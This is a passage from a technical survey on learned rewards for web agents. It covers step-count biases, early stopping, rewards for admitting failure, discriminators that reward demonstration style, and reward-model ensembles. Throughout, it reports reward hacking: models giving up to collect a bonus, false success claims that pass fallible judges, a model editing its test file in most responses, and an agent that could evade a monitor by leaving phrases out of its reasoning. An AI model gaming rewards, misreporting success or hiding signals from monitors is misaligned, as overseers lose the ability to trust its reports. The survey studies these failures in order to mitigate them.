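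Two common reward formulas are $\log D$, which is always negative, and $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive. If the discriminator can't tell the agent from the expert, $D$ is 0.5 at every step, and the undiscounted totals are as follows.

| Reward per step | 5 steps | 14 steps | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log D$ | −3.5 | −9.7 | Ending |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | +3.5 | +9.7 | Continuing |

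When the reward is $\log D$, every step's reward is negative, so the agent can avoid further losses by ending the run. A 14-step attempt would need a $D$ of about 0.78 at each step to match the total reward of a five-step attempt with a $D$ of 0.5. When the reward is $-\log(1-D)$, every step's reward is positive, so the agent gains by prolonging the run, perhaps by going back and forth between pages that also appear in the demonstrations.

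Kostrikov and colleagues tested the positive formula on a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop without falling. They fixed $D$ at 0.5, without using demonstrations or training the discriminator. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because a constant positive reward was enough to teach it to stay upright. On tasks that a robot arm should finish quickly, such as reaching a block, the same formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

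A third formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can give positive or negative rewards. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative. Agents then often learn to end the run early instead of imitating the expert.

The correction is to treat "the run has ended" as a state with its own learned reward, $r_{\text{end}}$, which continues forever. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the return from the last step becomes

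$$R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{end}}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r(s_T,a_T)$ is the reward for the last action. The discriminator learns $r_{\text{end}}$ by comparing the expert's ended runs with the agent's. If $D$ is 0.5 both before and after the end, then with $\log D$ and $\gamma = 0.95$ the total is $-0.693/0.05$, or about −13.9, whether the agent stops after five steps or fourteen. The preference for ending is gone. In practice, Kostrikov and colleagues found the closed formula unstable, so they added ended states to the training data and let the algorithm learn their value. The robot arm then learned quickly from the same kind of human demonstrations.

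The correction doesn't check whether the agent finished the task. Kostrikov and colleagues describe every ended state to the discriminator with the same marker and no other information, so a completed booking and an abandoned one would earn the same $r_{\text{end}}$. Any difference in reward has to come from earlier steps, where the discriminator may rely on superficial traits of the demonstrations. The experiments also concern physical control. For browser agents, the bias matters when developers add up scores for individual steps, not when a judge gives one score to the whole run.

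### Shorter runs can be better runs

During OpenWebRL's training, the average run shrank from 14.0 steps to 8.9 by round 80, while the agent's success rate in evaluations rose. The agent may simply have become more efficient. For the first 90 rounds, runs had a limit of 15 steps, and an agent that hit the limit scored zero, which favored finishing in fewer steps. The agent could also issue several browser actions in one step (click a search box, type, press Enter), so fewer steps did not necessarily mean fewer actions. Its demonstrations had already shown it short routes, because they were the shortest successful run available for each task.

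But that success was judged by models rather than people, and some of the shorter runs may still have been premature stops. A developer could check for this by running the same tasks before and after training and measuring true success separately for short and long runs. Suppose the share of runs under eight steps grows from 20% to 60%. If about 80% of these short runs succeed both before and after training, the agent has probably become more efficient. If their success rate drops from 80% to 50%, the agent may be stopping early on tasks that need more work. Comparing an agent's short runs with its long ones would be misleading because hard tasks take longer, as the long failures in *CURA* suggest.

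Agents can also stop after meeting only some of the user's requirements. In one OpenWebRL run, the user wanted the five-star dentist closest to zip code 98011. The site listed dentists in Quincy, Washington. The agent filtered them by rating but never changed the location, and it ended the run after four steps with a Quincy dentist as its answer, which the judge rejected. Yang and colleagues reviewed 100 failed runs and attributed 27% to faulty reasoning or missing knowledge, including shopping tasks where the agent met most of the conditions but overlooked one. They don't report whether such omissions became more frequent as runs got shorter.

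The most direct test would be to block the "done" action and make the agent continue from the same page. If the agent then completes the booking, it had stopped too soon, but if it makes no further progress, stopping early didn't change the outcome. However, an agent forced to continue after a correct booking might book a second room.

Neither project ran this test, though both have related results. Yang and colleagues raised the limit for their 8-billion-parameter agent from 30 steps to 50, and average success rose only from 68.7% to 69.2%. So the limit was cutting off few successes, but the agent could still stop at any point. Kumar and colleagues gave 70 failed tasks to a stronger planning model, which completed 23 of them. Because the planner changed, this doesn't show that the original agent would have succeeded by continuing.

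### Paying for honest reports of failure

Rewarding an agent for admitting that it doesn't know can teach it to stop early. Liu and colleagues first gave a 3-billion-parameter agent a reward of 0.5 for answering "I don't know" whenever no run in the group found the correct answer. The agent exploited this by giving up on hard questions instead of searching, and its accuracy improved less than with the ordinary reward.

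The more often the agent gives up, the more questions there are on which giving up earns more than trying. Suppose each serious attempt finds the answer with probability $p$, in a group of eight. If the other seven runs all try, giving up earns $0.5(1-p)^7$ on average, because the bonus disappears if any of them succeeds. That exceeds $p$, the average reward for trying, only when $p$ is below about 15%. If the other seven all give up, the bonus is certain, so giving up earns more than trying whenever $p$ is below 50%.

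*BAPO* therefore applies the bonus selectively. Early in training, the bonus stays off unless fewer than 5% of answers are admissions. After accuracy on validation questions levels off, it applies only where the eight runs give fewer than four different answers, since varied answers suggest the agent is still exploring. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 15.8 points on a score that combines accuracy with precision, with no loss of average accuracy.

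The rewards come from reference answers. With a fallible judge instead, the scheme could fail, because accepting one false claim would make the group appear to have solved the task and cancel the bonus for every honest run. If the other seven runs all make false claims and the judge accepts each with 20% probability, independently, the bonus survives only 21% of the time. Admitting failure then earns about 0.10 on average, while a false claim earns 0.20.

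Discounting would also make giving up early more attractive. Suppose an honest agent earns 0.5 for admitting failure and 1 for success, with a discount factor of 0.95. Admitting failure after one step is worth 0.475. Trying for 14 steps and then reporting the result truthfully is worth $0.488\,(p + 0.5(1-p))$, where $p$ is the chance of success. This is better only if $p$ exceeds about 95%. Without discounting, trying first would never be worse than giving up immediately.

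Tasks known to be impossible could provide more reliable labels for admissions of failure. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, build such tasks by finding the tools that successful runs depend on and removing them. Human reviewers confirmed more than 94% of the resulting labels. Cheng and colleagues use the tasks to test agents, but a trainer could mix them with the original, solvable versions so that an agent could not maximize its reward by always claiming success or always giving up. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to reward web or computer agents for admitting failure while a learned judge supplies the rest of the reward.

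### Penalties for false claims

A trainer could instead charge the agent for claims that the judge rejects. With a penalty of $k$, a false claim earns $f - (1-f)k$ on average, where $f$ is the false-acceptance rate, and it pays only if

$$f > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

For $f = 0.2$, a penalty above 0.25 is enough to deter false claims. If the judge accepts a convincing kind of failure 99% of the time, the penalty would need to be above 99. Large penalties also discourage honest claims by an agent that is unsure whether it has succeeded. In the earlier example, the agent succeeds 30% of the time and the judge accepts 42.5% of its claims. A penalty of 1 makes its average claim worth −0.15, so the agent would do better to let its steps run out, even when it has finished the task.

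The best evidence for such penalties comes from a much smaller task, placing a cursor on a named button or icon. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this in *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback*. The model could move the cursor up to four times and output "STOP" to accept its position. The reward included a penalty for stopping off target. Without that penalty, the model was making only one move within about 20 training steps, and it never learned to correct itself. With the penalty, it also made single moves for a while but later began to make corrections. On a benchmark of high-resolution screens, the model trained with the penalty made more than one move in 9.4% of cases, compared with 0.1% without it, and was more accurate. But the penalty required knowing the true position of every target, so it relied on a checker.

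### Step limits and rewards for brevity

Yang and colleagues trained otherwise identical agents with different step limits. The table gives their success rates.

| Step limit in training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.6% | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| 15 | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| 30 | 66.7% | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| 15, then 30 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |

The limit of 10 steps did the most harm on the two benchmarks with longer tasks, where runs by a much larger model averaged 11.5 and 14.2 steps, compared with 8.0 on WebVoyager. A tight limit can make a full attempt impossible, so that a premature claim of success is the only way to earn reward. But the success rates don't show whether the agents made more false claims. The two-stage schedule did best, but its second stage added 50 rounds, so extra training may explain part of the gain.

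It is safer to discourage waste by rewarding brevity only in successful runs, as *SAAS* (2026) does for search agents. When a question requires searching, *SAAS* takes the fewest searches in any correct run, $N_{\min}$, and subtracts $\alpha\max(0, N - N_{\min})$ from the reward of a correct run with $N$ searches. The penalty doesn't apply to wrong answers, so searching less doesn't raise their reward.

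With a learned judge, however, a run would count as correct whenever the judge accepted it. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.02 per step, and the judge accepts two false claims of success that took five steps each and two real successes that took fourteen each. The false claims score 1 and the real successes score 0.82, so GRPO gives the false claims an advantage of +1 and the real successes −1. Without the length term, all four runs would have scored 1 and training would have discarded the group.

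### Evidence before the end

OpenWebRL requires a final answer, but an agent can meet that requirement with a false one. A stricter rule could disable "done" until the agent has opened the page that displays the reservation and the environment has confirmed the hotel, dates and breakfast rate there. The agent could then not end the run at the review page. Someone would have to specify the evidence required for each kind of task, which is part of the work of writing a checker. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a web or computer agent under such a rule.

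Kumar and colleagues built a looser safeguard for agents already in use, a monitor that tracks signs of trouble such as unusual screen changes and phrases like "not working" in the agent's reasoning. It flagged 42.3% of failed runs, typically 31 steps before they ended, and 6.6% of successful ones. Passing flagged tasks to a stronger planner raised the number of fully solved tasks from 290 to 305. The agent had never trained against this monitor. If trainers penalized the monitor's alarms, an agent could avoid some of them by leaving phrases like "not working" out of its reasoning.

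## When does the reward teach the style of the demonstrations instead of the task?

A discriminator rewards the agent for runs that look like demonstrations, whether or not they succeed. If the demonstrations differ from the agent's runs in ways unrelated to success, the agent can earn reward by removing those differences without getting better at the task, such as booking hotels.

### What the discriminator rewards

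Let $D(\tau)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that run $\tau$ is a demonstration. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{demonstrations}}[\log D(\tau)] + \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{agent}}[\log(1 - D(\tau))].$$

The first term favours scores near 1 for demonstrations, and the second favours scores near 0 for the agent's runs. Neither term refers to success. If $\rho(\tau)$ and $\pi(\tau)$ are the probabilities of a run under the demonstrators and the agent, the best possible discriminator is $D = \rho/(\rho + \pi)$. One common reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, then equals

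$$\log \frac{\rho(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}.$$

The agent therefore earns reward for any feature that is more common in the demonstrations than in its own runs. These features can include correct dates, if the agent often gets them wrong, but also a certain wording or layout, a habit of typing dates instead of clicking them, or a preference for one travel site. Run length can be rewarded in the same way, in addition to the bias towards shorter or longer runs that some reward formulas create by themselves.

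Suppose travel clerks record 100 correct bookings, each ending with a summary of the hotel, dates and price. The agent gets the dates right in 40% of its runs and has never written a summary. The table compares three discriminators by the value of the objective, which can't exceed 0.

| What the discriminator uses | Value of the objective |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always gives 0.5) | −1.39 |
| Only whether the dates are right | −0.84 |
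| Only whether there is a summary (gives 0.99 or 0.01) | −0.02 |

The discriminator that looks only for a summary is almost perfect, so learning to read dates as well would barely improve it. Its reward is $\log(0.99/0.01)$, or about +4.6, for a run with a summary and −4.6 for a run without one, whether or not the booking is correct. If the agent writes its first summary in a run that booked the wrong dates, and the other three runs in the GRPO group have no summary, the run with the wrong booking gets an advantage of +1.73. A run with a correct booking in the same group gets −0.58.

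Adversarial training partly fixes this because the discriminator keeps learning. Once the agent summarizes every run, the summary no longer distinguishes the agent's runs from the demonstrations, and the discriminator has to rely on another difference, such as the dates or the travel site the clerks preferred.

The agent can't control some of the differences between its runs and the demonstrations. If the clerks recorded their bookings before the hotel redesigned its website, the old logo distinguishes every demonstration from the agent's runs. Those runs then all get similarly low scores, so the agent has little to learn from, even though it isn't exploiting the reward.

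### Why successful demonstrations can't show which features matter

In the clerks' recordings, correct dates and tidy summaries always occur together. To learn which one matters, a learner would need a correct booking without a summary, marked as good, or a wrong booking with a summary, marked as bad. The demonstrations contain neither, and although the agent's own runs may contain both, the objective treats all of those runs as examples to reject, including the correct bookings. More recordings by the same clerks would still show correct dates and tidy summaries together.

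Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied this problem with simulated robot arms, using 100 human demonstrations for each task and a discriminator that received single camera images. They argue that the problem grows as the agent improves. At first, the discriminator can recognize the agent by its clumsiness. Once the agent grips and lifts like the demonstrator, the discriminator has to rely more on irrelevant differences, such as the position of a block that plays no part in the task. The reward then reflects the quality of an attempt less closely, and the agent performs worse. In their experiments, ordinary adversarial imitation could learn to lift a block but failed when two extra blocks lay in the workspace.

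Their remedy, TRAIL, uses images that differ only in irrelevant ways. The first frames of each attempt serve this purpose, since neither the person nor the agent has done anything useful yet. The discriminator is trained to maximize

$$G(s_E, s_A) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy}(\hat s_E, \hat s_A) \ge \tfrac12\big]\; G(\hat s_E, \hat s_A),$$

where $G$ is the ordinary objective, $s_E$ and $s_A$ are frames from the demonstrations and the agent, and the hats mark early frames. Whenever the discriminator sorts the early frames with an accuracy of at least 50%, the second term pushes it to unlearn whatever it used. Żołna and colleagues also cut the agent's attempts short when they began to look successful. This kept successful states rarer in the agent's data than in the demonstrations, so the discriminator could still associate them with the demonstrators.

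TRAIL matched the demonstrators on all four main tasks, which involved lifting, stacking and inserting objects. A version with the cut-off but without the constraint on early frames did worse on every task and failed completely at insertion. It also got worse at lifting when the gripper in the demonstrations had a different colour, but TRAIL still learned the task.

The same constraint could stop a browser agent's discriminator from using an old logo or the size of the clerks' browser windows, because both are visible in the first screenshot. It wouldn't stop the discriminator from using the tidy summary, which appears only at the end. General methods for keeping a discriminator simple aren't a safe substitute. Żołna and colleagues point out that an irrelevant cue is often easier to use than a relevant one, so strong regularization can make the problem worse.

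### Learning to answer like an expert

Three recent projects have trained language models with rewards learned from demonstrations. Their tasks are mostly mathematics, exam questions, poems, stories and bug fixes, where the model writes one response. None trained an agent that uses a browser.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, a single language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic compares it with the expert's answer to the same question, then either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. On the mathematical tasks, the critic earns 1 for identifying the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie has the higher expected reward unless the critic is more than 55% confident.

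The three datasets were Countdown, DeepMath and a collection of about 40,000 published poems. Countdown has 131,000 puzzles that ask for an expression equal to 24, with solutions by GPT-5, and DeepMath has about 103,000 mathematics problems. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the learned reward solved 54.4% of test puzzles, compared with 40.7% after plain imitation of the solutions and 57.7% after training with a checker. On poetry, GPT-5 rated the poem by a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the learned reward above the published one in 25.0% of cases, compared with 5.9% after plain imitation.

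Without further safeguards, the model exploited the critic by cycling through a fixed set of strategies, returning to old ones once the critic could no longer recognize them. After about 300 training steps, the critic's reward swung widely, and eventually the critic labeled every comparison a tie. The remedy was a replay buffer, which stores the model's past answers and supplies half of the critic's training examples. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath with each component removed in turn.

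| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No option to declare a tie | 38.6% |
| Critic assesses one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning first | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |
| Plain imitation, for comparison | 35.7% |
| Training with a checker, for comparison | 50.9% |

Each figure has a standard error of nearly two points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. But without the replay buffer, the advantage over plain imitation disappeared. On poetry, the policy and critic rewards kept oscillating even with all the safeguards, although the poems improved overall.

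These tasks are also unusually favourable for a discriminator. The DeepMath demonstrations were final answers without worked solutions, so the critic was always given the correct answer and had hardly any style to learn from. A critic comparing two hotel bookings would have a clerk's whole run, including the clerk's habits, but might not have the page that shows which dates the agent booked.

### Learning to reason like an expert

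Worked solutions contain more style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) used solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedReason) and difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro). People wrote the GSM8K solutions, and language models wrote the others.

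Fanconi and colleagues warn that labelling all expert solutions as positive and all of the policy's solutions as negative teaches the discriminator to recognize style. InversePRM, which Choudhury tested on household tasks, labels its steps this way. Fanconi and colleagues instead label the policy's solutions as positive if they reach the same final answer as the expert, and as negative if they don't. They also create negative examples by introducing mistakes into expert solutions, for instance by changing a plus to a minus.

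When the learned reward gave one score at the end of each solution, training on it beat plain imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. Only the three gains on GSM8K, of about 14 to 16 points, clearly exceed the margins of error. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8%, compared with 70.1% after imitation and 89.0% with a checker.

However, the same model reached only 38.4% when the discriminator scored every token. Fanconi and colleagues attribute such instability to individual misclassifications, which affect the reward more when there are more scores. They also report that the learned reward sometimes rose without a lasting gain in accuracy, more often when the discriminator scored frequently. In those cases too, the discriminator's accuracy could fall towards 50%. At 50%, the discriminator can no longer separate the two groups, but the policy may still not have learned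 to solve the problems.

If a question has one correct answer, comparing the policy's answer with the expert's is a check for correctness, although Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as needing no external verifier. They also kept the version of each model with the highest validation accuracy, which requires an answer key and limits the damage from overoptimization. A web agent's success can't be checked so easily, because a clerk and an agent may both report "booked, 14 to 16 May" when only the clerk made a reservation.

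### Adding the demonstrators' style to a checkable task

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a discriminator for what a checker leaves out. A response $y$ earns

$$R(y) = \mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes the check}] \cdot D(\phi(y)),$$

where $\phi$ selects the features that the discriminator receives. A response that fails the check earns nothing, however much it resembles a demonstration.

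Damani and colleagues' experiment on fixing bugs in Python programs separates style from success most clearly. It used 22,000 buggy programs with human fixes and 500 test programs. People usually fix a bug by changing a few tokens. Training on the unit tests alone made Qwen2.5-7B more accurate, but the model learned to rewrite whole programs despite an instruction not to. Training on the discriminator alone produced small, human-like edits but didn't improve accuracy. The combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small. They conclude that edit style is easier to learn from demonstrations than correctness, since the size of a change is more directly visible than whether it is correct.

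They also trained a model to write stories, using 25,000 human stories and a language model's preferences in place of a strict check. When the discriminator received the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. The problem eased when another model first reduced each story to a short description of its plot, style and tone. With these descriptions, the model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, as scored by a judge that wasn't used in training.

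In the third task, imitating the demonstrations reduced exploitation of the reward. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return two files, its solution and an unchanged test file. The reward came from running the solution against the returned test file, so the model could earn it by editing the test. OpenAI's o4-mini supplied the demonstrations, 10% of which contained this trick. A model trained on the flawed test alone used the trick in more than 96% of its responses, even with a KL penalty. With the discriminator, the rate rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Damani and colleagues suspect that once the trick became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the model had written the response.

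This protection works only if the trick looks different from most demonstrations. An edited test file looks different, but a hotel booking for the wrong dates may end on the same confirmation page as a correct one.

If a fallible judge replaces the check, the style score can also outweigh the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of successes and 20% of failures, and the discriminator scores runs only on whether they include a summary. A correct booking without a summary then earns 0.95 × 0.01 on average, or about 0.01, while a wrong booking with a summary earns 0.2 × 0.99, or about 0.20. Using $\phi$ to remove the summary before the discriminator receives the run would prevent this.

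### Habits copied before reinforcement learning

Developers often train an agent to imitate demonstrations directly before they train it with the reward. An agent that writes like its demonstrators may therefore have learned the style during this warm-up rather than from the reward.

OpenWebRL shows how much imitating example runs before reinforcement learning can affect the final agent. Its reward came from judges that never compared the agent's runs with demonstrations. Yang and colleagues started reinforcement learning from four versions of the same model. One had no warm-up, two had imitated about 400 runs (for one or three passes through the data), and the last had imitated about 1,900 runs for three passes. All three warm-ups led to better results than none. But the agent with 1,900 runs soon stopped improving and finished below the one that had made three passes through the 400.

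Yang and colleagues suggest that heavier imitation may have made the agent less adaptable, or given it habits that were hard to refine with reinforcement learning. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the two sets of demonstrations differed in more than size. The smaller set contained the shortest successful run for each of 412 tasks on 70 popular websites, while the larger set covered a broader and less carefully selected range of tasks. Yang and colleagues also don't report which habits the agents copied, so the result is only indirect evidence about style.

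An agent can keep habits copied from demonstrations when the reward doesn't depend on them. If every run in a GRPO group ends with a tidy summary, the presence of a summary can't account for differences in their scores, so training doesn't specifically push the agent to drop it.

A developer could separate the two causes by measuring a habit before the warm-up, after it, and at the end of reinforcement learning. If the share of runs with a summary goes from 5% to 80% to 82%, the agent copied the habit during the warm-up. If it goes from 5% to 10% to 95%, something in reinforcement learning encouraged it. A second training run with a reward that ignores the demonstrations would then show whether the discriminator was responsible. The bug-fixing experiment comes close to such a test because Damani and colleagues skipped the warm-up, so the small edits learned under the discriminator alone can't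 be habits from an imitation stage.

### When the style is part of the task

A programmer reviewing a bug fix has good reason to prefer a small edit to a rewritten program, even if both pass the tests. In the story experiment, more than half of the stories written by the model without a discriminator had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. A reader might like each of the model's stories and still object to how many of them are ominous.

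Similarly, clerks booking hotels may always read the cancellation terms before paying, or use a particular site because their company has a contract with it. An agent that copies these habits serves its user better than one that only books the right room. But the preference for a site could also just reflect which clerk made the recordings, and nothing in the demonstrations distinguishes the two cases. Someone has to decide which habits count, and Damani and colleagues build that decision into $\phi$.

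### Breaking the link between style and success

If a developer can tell which of the agent's runs succeeded, the most direct remedy is to count those runs as positive examples when training the reward. Fanconi and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The trained model solved 31% of problems when all of the policy's solutions counted as negative, and 56% when those that matched the expert's answer counted as positive. With this change, the policy's own style appears in both positive and negative examples, so style alone no longer identifies the positive ones. For web agents, people would have to supply the labels, and the remedy would be incomplete if none of the failed runs resembled a demonstration. For example, if only successful runs included a summary, the reward would still treat a summary as a sign of success.

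*Style-matched* examples fill that gap. For the booking task, the training data would contain all four combinations in equal numbers.

| | Tidy summary | No summary |
|---|---|---|
| Correct booking | Positive | Positive |
| Wrong booking | Negative | Negative |

The summary now carries no information about the label, so the discriminator has to use something else. Fanconi and colleagues corrupted expert solutions to produce negative examples in an expert's style. Adding them hardly changed the trained model's accuracy, but it improved the reward. The probability that a correct solution scored higher than a wrong one rose from 77% to 85%, and the correlation between reward and formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11. For computer tasks, Song and colleagues created comparable examples for their video judge by pairing recordings with mismatched instructions. Such artificial errors may differ from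 the ones an agent makes, and a discriminator could learn to recognize the editing instead of the failure.

Developers can also use matched examples to test a finished reward model. They could add a summary to a run without changing the booking, then change the booked dates without changing the summary, and compare how much the score changes in each case. Su ran the first kind of test by reformatting answers for GPT-4o.

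Demonstrations from several sources help less than one might expect. Suppose half of the clerks write summaries and the agent does so in 5% of its runs. A summary still receives a reward of $\log(0.5/0.05)$, or about 2.3, which disappears only when the agent also writes summaries half of the time. Variety does help in one way. A run without a summary can now also resemble a demonstration, so learning to use the dates improves the discriminator more. None of these projects tested how the number of demonstrators affects the result. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) proposes a related remedy, a penalty meant to keep the discriminator from relying on features that predict the label only within the training set.

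The remaining option is to remove surface features before the discriminator receives the run, as the short descriptions did for stories. A web agent's developer could delete the closing message, convert every way of entering a date into the same action, and keep only the record of what the website displayed. The developer would have to know the shortcuts in advance. As with judges, deleting the closing message can also delete the answer to a user's question. If a language model writes the shortened description, it may repeat the agent's false claims.

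## Does combining several reward models help?

Combining reward models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If one of three models accepts a hotel booking that stopped at the review page and the other two reject it, a majority vote corrects the error. If all three accept it, training reinforces the failure just as it would with a single model.

### Ways to combine scores

Suppose $J$ reward models give the same run the scores $r_1,\dots,r_J$. The simplest combination is their mean, $\bar r$. A *worst-case* combination uses the lowest score. A *variance penalty* lowers the mean when the models disagree:

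$$\bar r - w\,\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j-\bar r)^2,$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. Yes-or-no verdicts can also go to a *majority vote* or a *unanimous vote*, which gives a reward only if every judge accepts. The table shows the reward under each rule for three judges, with $w = 0.5$.

| Judges that accept | Mean | Mean minus variance penalty | Majority | Worst case or unanimous |
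|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For yes-or-no verdicts, taking the worst-case verdict is the same as requiring a unanimous yes. The rules for combining verdicts differ only when the judges disagree, so a failed attempt that fools all three judges earns the full reward under every rule.

### What correlation does

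Suppose three judges each accept 20% of failures. If their errors are independent, all three accept a given failure with probability $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. At least two accept it with probability $3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3$, or 10.4%. If the judges always make the same errors, unanimous and majority votes both still accept 20% of failures.

Requiring unanimity also rejects more true successes. If each judge accepts 95% of them, three independent judges unanimously accept only 86%. The table also includes a case between the extremes, where the judges share one verdict on half of the runs and decide independently on the rest, so their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5. The last column applies the earlier precision limit to an agent that starts with a 30% success rate.

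| Rule | Correlation | Failures accepted | Successes accepted | Limit on true success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | – | 20% | 95% | 67% |
| Majority | 0 | 10.4% | 99% | 80% |
| Unanimous | 0 | 0.8% | 86% | 98% |
| Majority | 0.5 | 15.2% | 97% | 73% |
| Unanimous | 0.5 | 10.4% | 90% | 79% |
| Either vote | 1 | 20% | 95% | 67% |

A unanimous vote of three judges accepts 13 times as many failures when their errors have a correlation of 0.5 as when their errors are independent. The difference matters most on hard tasks. For an agent that starts at 2% success, the limit is 9% with one judge, 15% with a unanimous vote of three judges at that correlation, and 69% if the three judges' errors are independent.

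For graded scores, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, the error of the mean score, $\bar e$, has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

The first term shrinks as judges join the panel, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. In terms of variance, $J$ judges are therefore worth only

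$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, three judges are worth 1.5, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language-model judges on a text-classification task. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In about half of these shared errors, the judges wrongly chose "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. The judges therefore shared a bias, as well as finding some of the same items hard.

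### Early results with text rewards

Researchers first tested ensembles against overoptimization on single written answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judgment. They trained five small reward models from the same pretrained model on the same preference labels. The five differed only in the random seed, which set the initial values of the output layer and the order of the training data. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

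The first experiments used best-of-*n*, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Selecting answers by the ensemble's worst-case score or with a variance penalty led to no overoptimization, with or without flipped labels. Selecting by the plain mean led to overoptimization when labels were flipped. Compared with the average single model, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones.

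Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, and the two conservative rules alone reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty did, Coste and colleagues found. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the gold score. With flipped labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. This fits the idea that a policy trained on the mean can exploit whichever member overrates an answer.

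Randomly flipped labels don't give ensemble members a shared systematic bias, which may have favoured ensembling. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) instead used human preferences for two of their three tasks, summarizing forum posts and acting as a helpful assistant. The third task was writing factually accurate news summaries. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues.

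On ordinary test data, all 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time. On forum summaries, best-of-*n* answers chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat the untrained policy's answers 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning and 90.0% with one that varied the pretraining. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may share some of the ensembles' errors. A prompted language model also favoured the ensembles, but it detected more reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

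Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that every reward model in an ensemble rewarded. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained them. Forum summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

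Training against the individual reward models produced the same habits, and adding more reward models with the same preference to the ensemble wouldn't have prevented them. One proposed explanation is that training moves the policy towards answers far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so the error can't be detected from disagreement between them.

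### What a search can exploit

Afrin and Shihab explain mathematically why disagreement can miss such errors. They write judge $j$'s score for an answer as

$$r_j = q + b_j + e_j,$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $b_j$ is an offset that the judge applies to every answer to the same prompt, and $e_j$ is an error that varies between answers. An offset raises all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which answer wins. The exploitable part is the average of the $e_j$.

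Suppose each $e_j$ is the sum of an error $c$ that all judges share and an independent error $u_j$ of the judge's own. Averaging leaves $c$ untouched and shrinks the rest:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

where $D$ is the variance of the judges' scores for one answer and the offsets are equal. The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula. For example, four judges with $\mathrm{Var}(c) = 0.9$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u) = 0.1$ have an expected disagreement of only 0.075, but the variance of their average error is 0.925. If the two variances are swapped, disagreement rises to 0.675 and the variance of the average error falls to 0.325. The panel that disagrees more is safer here.

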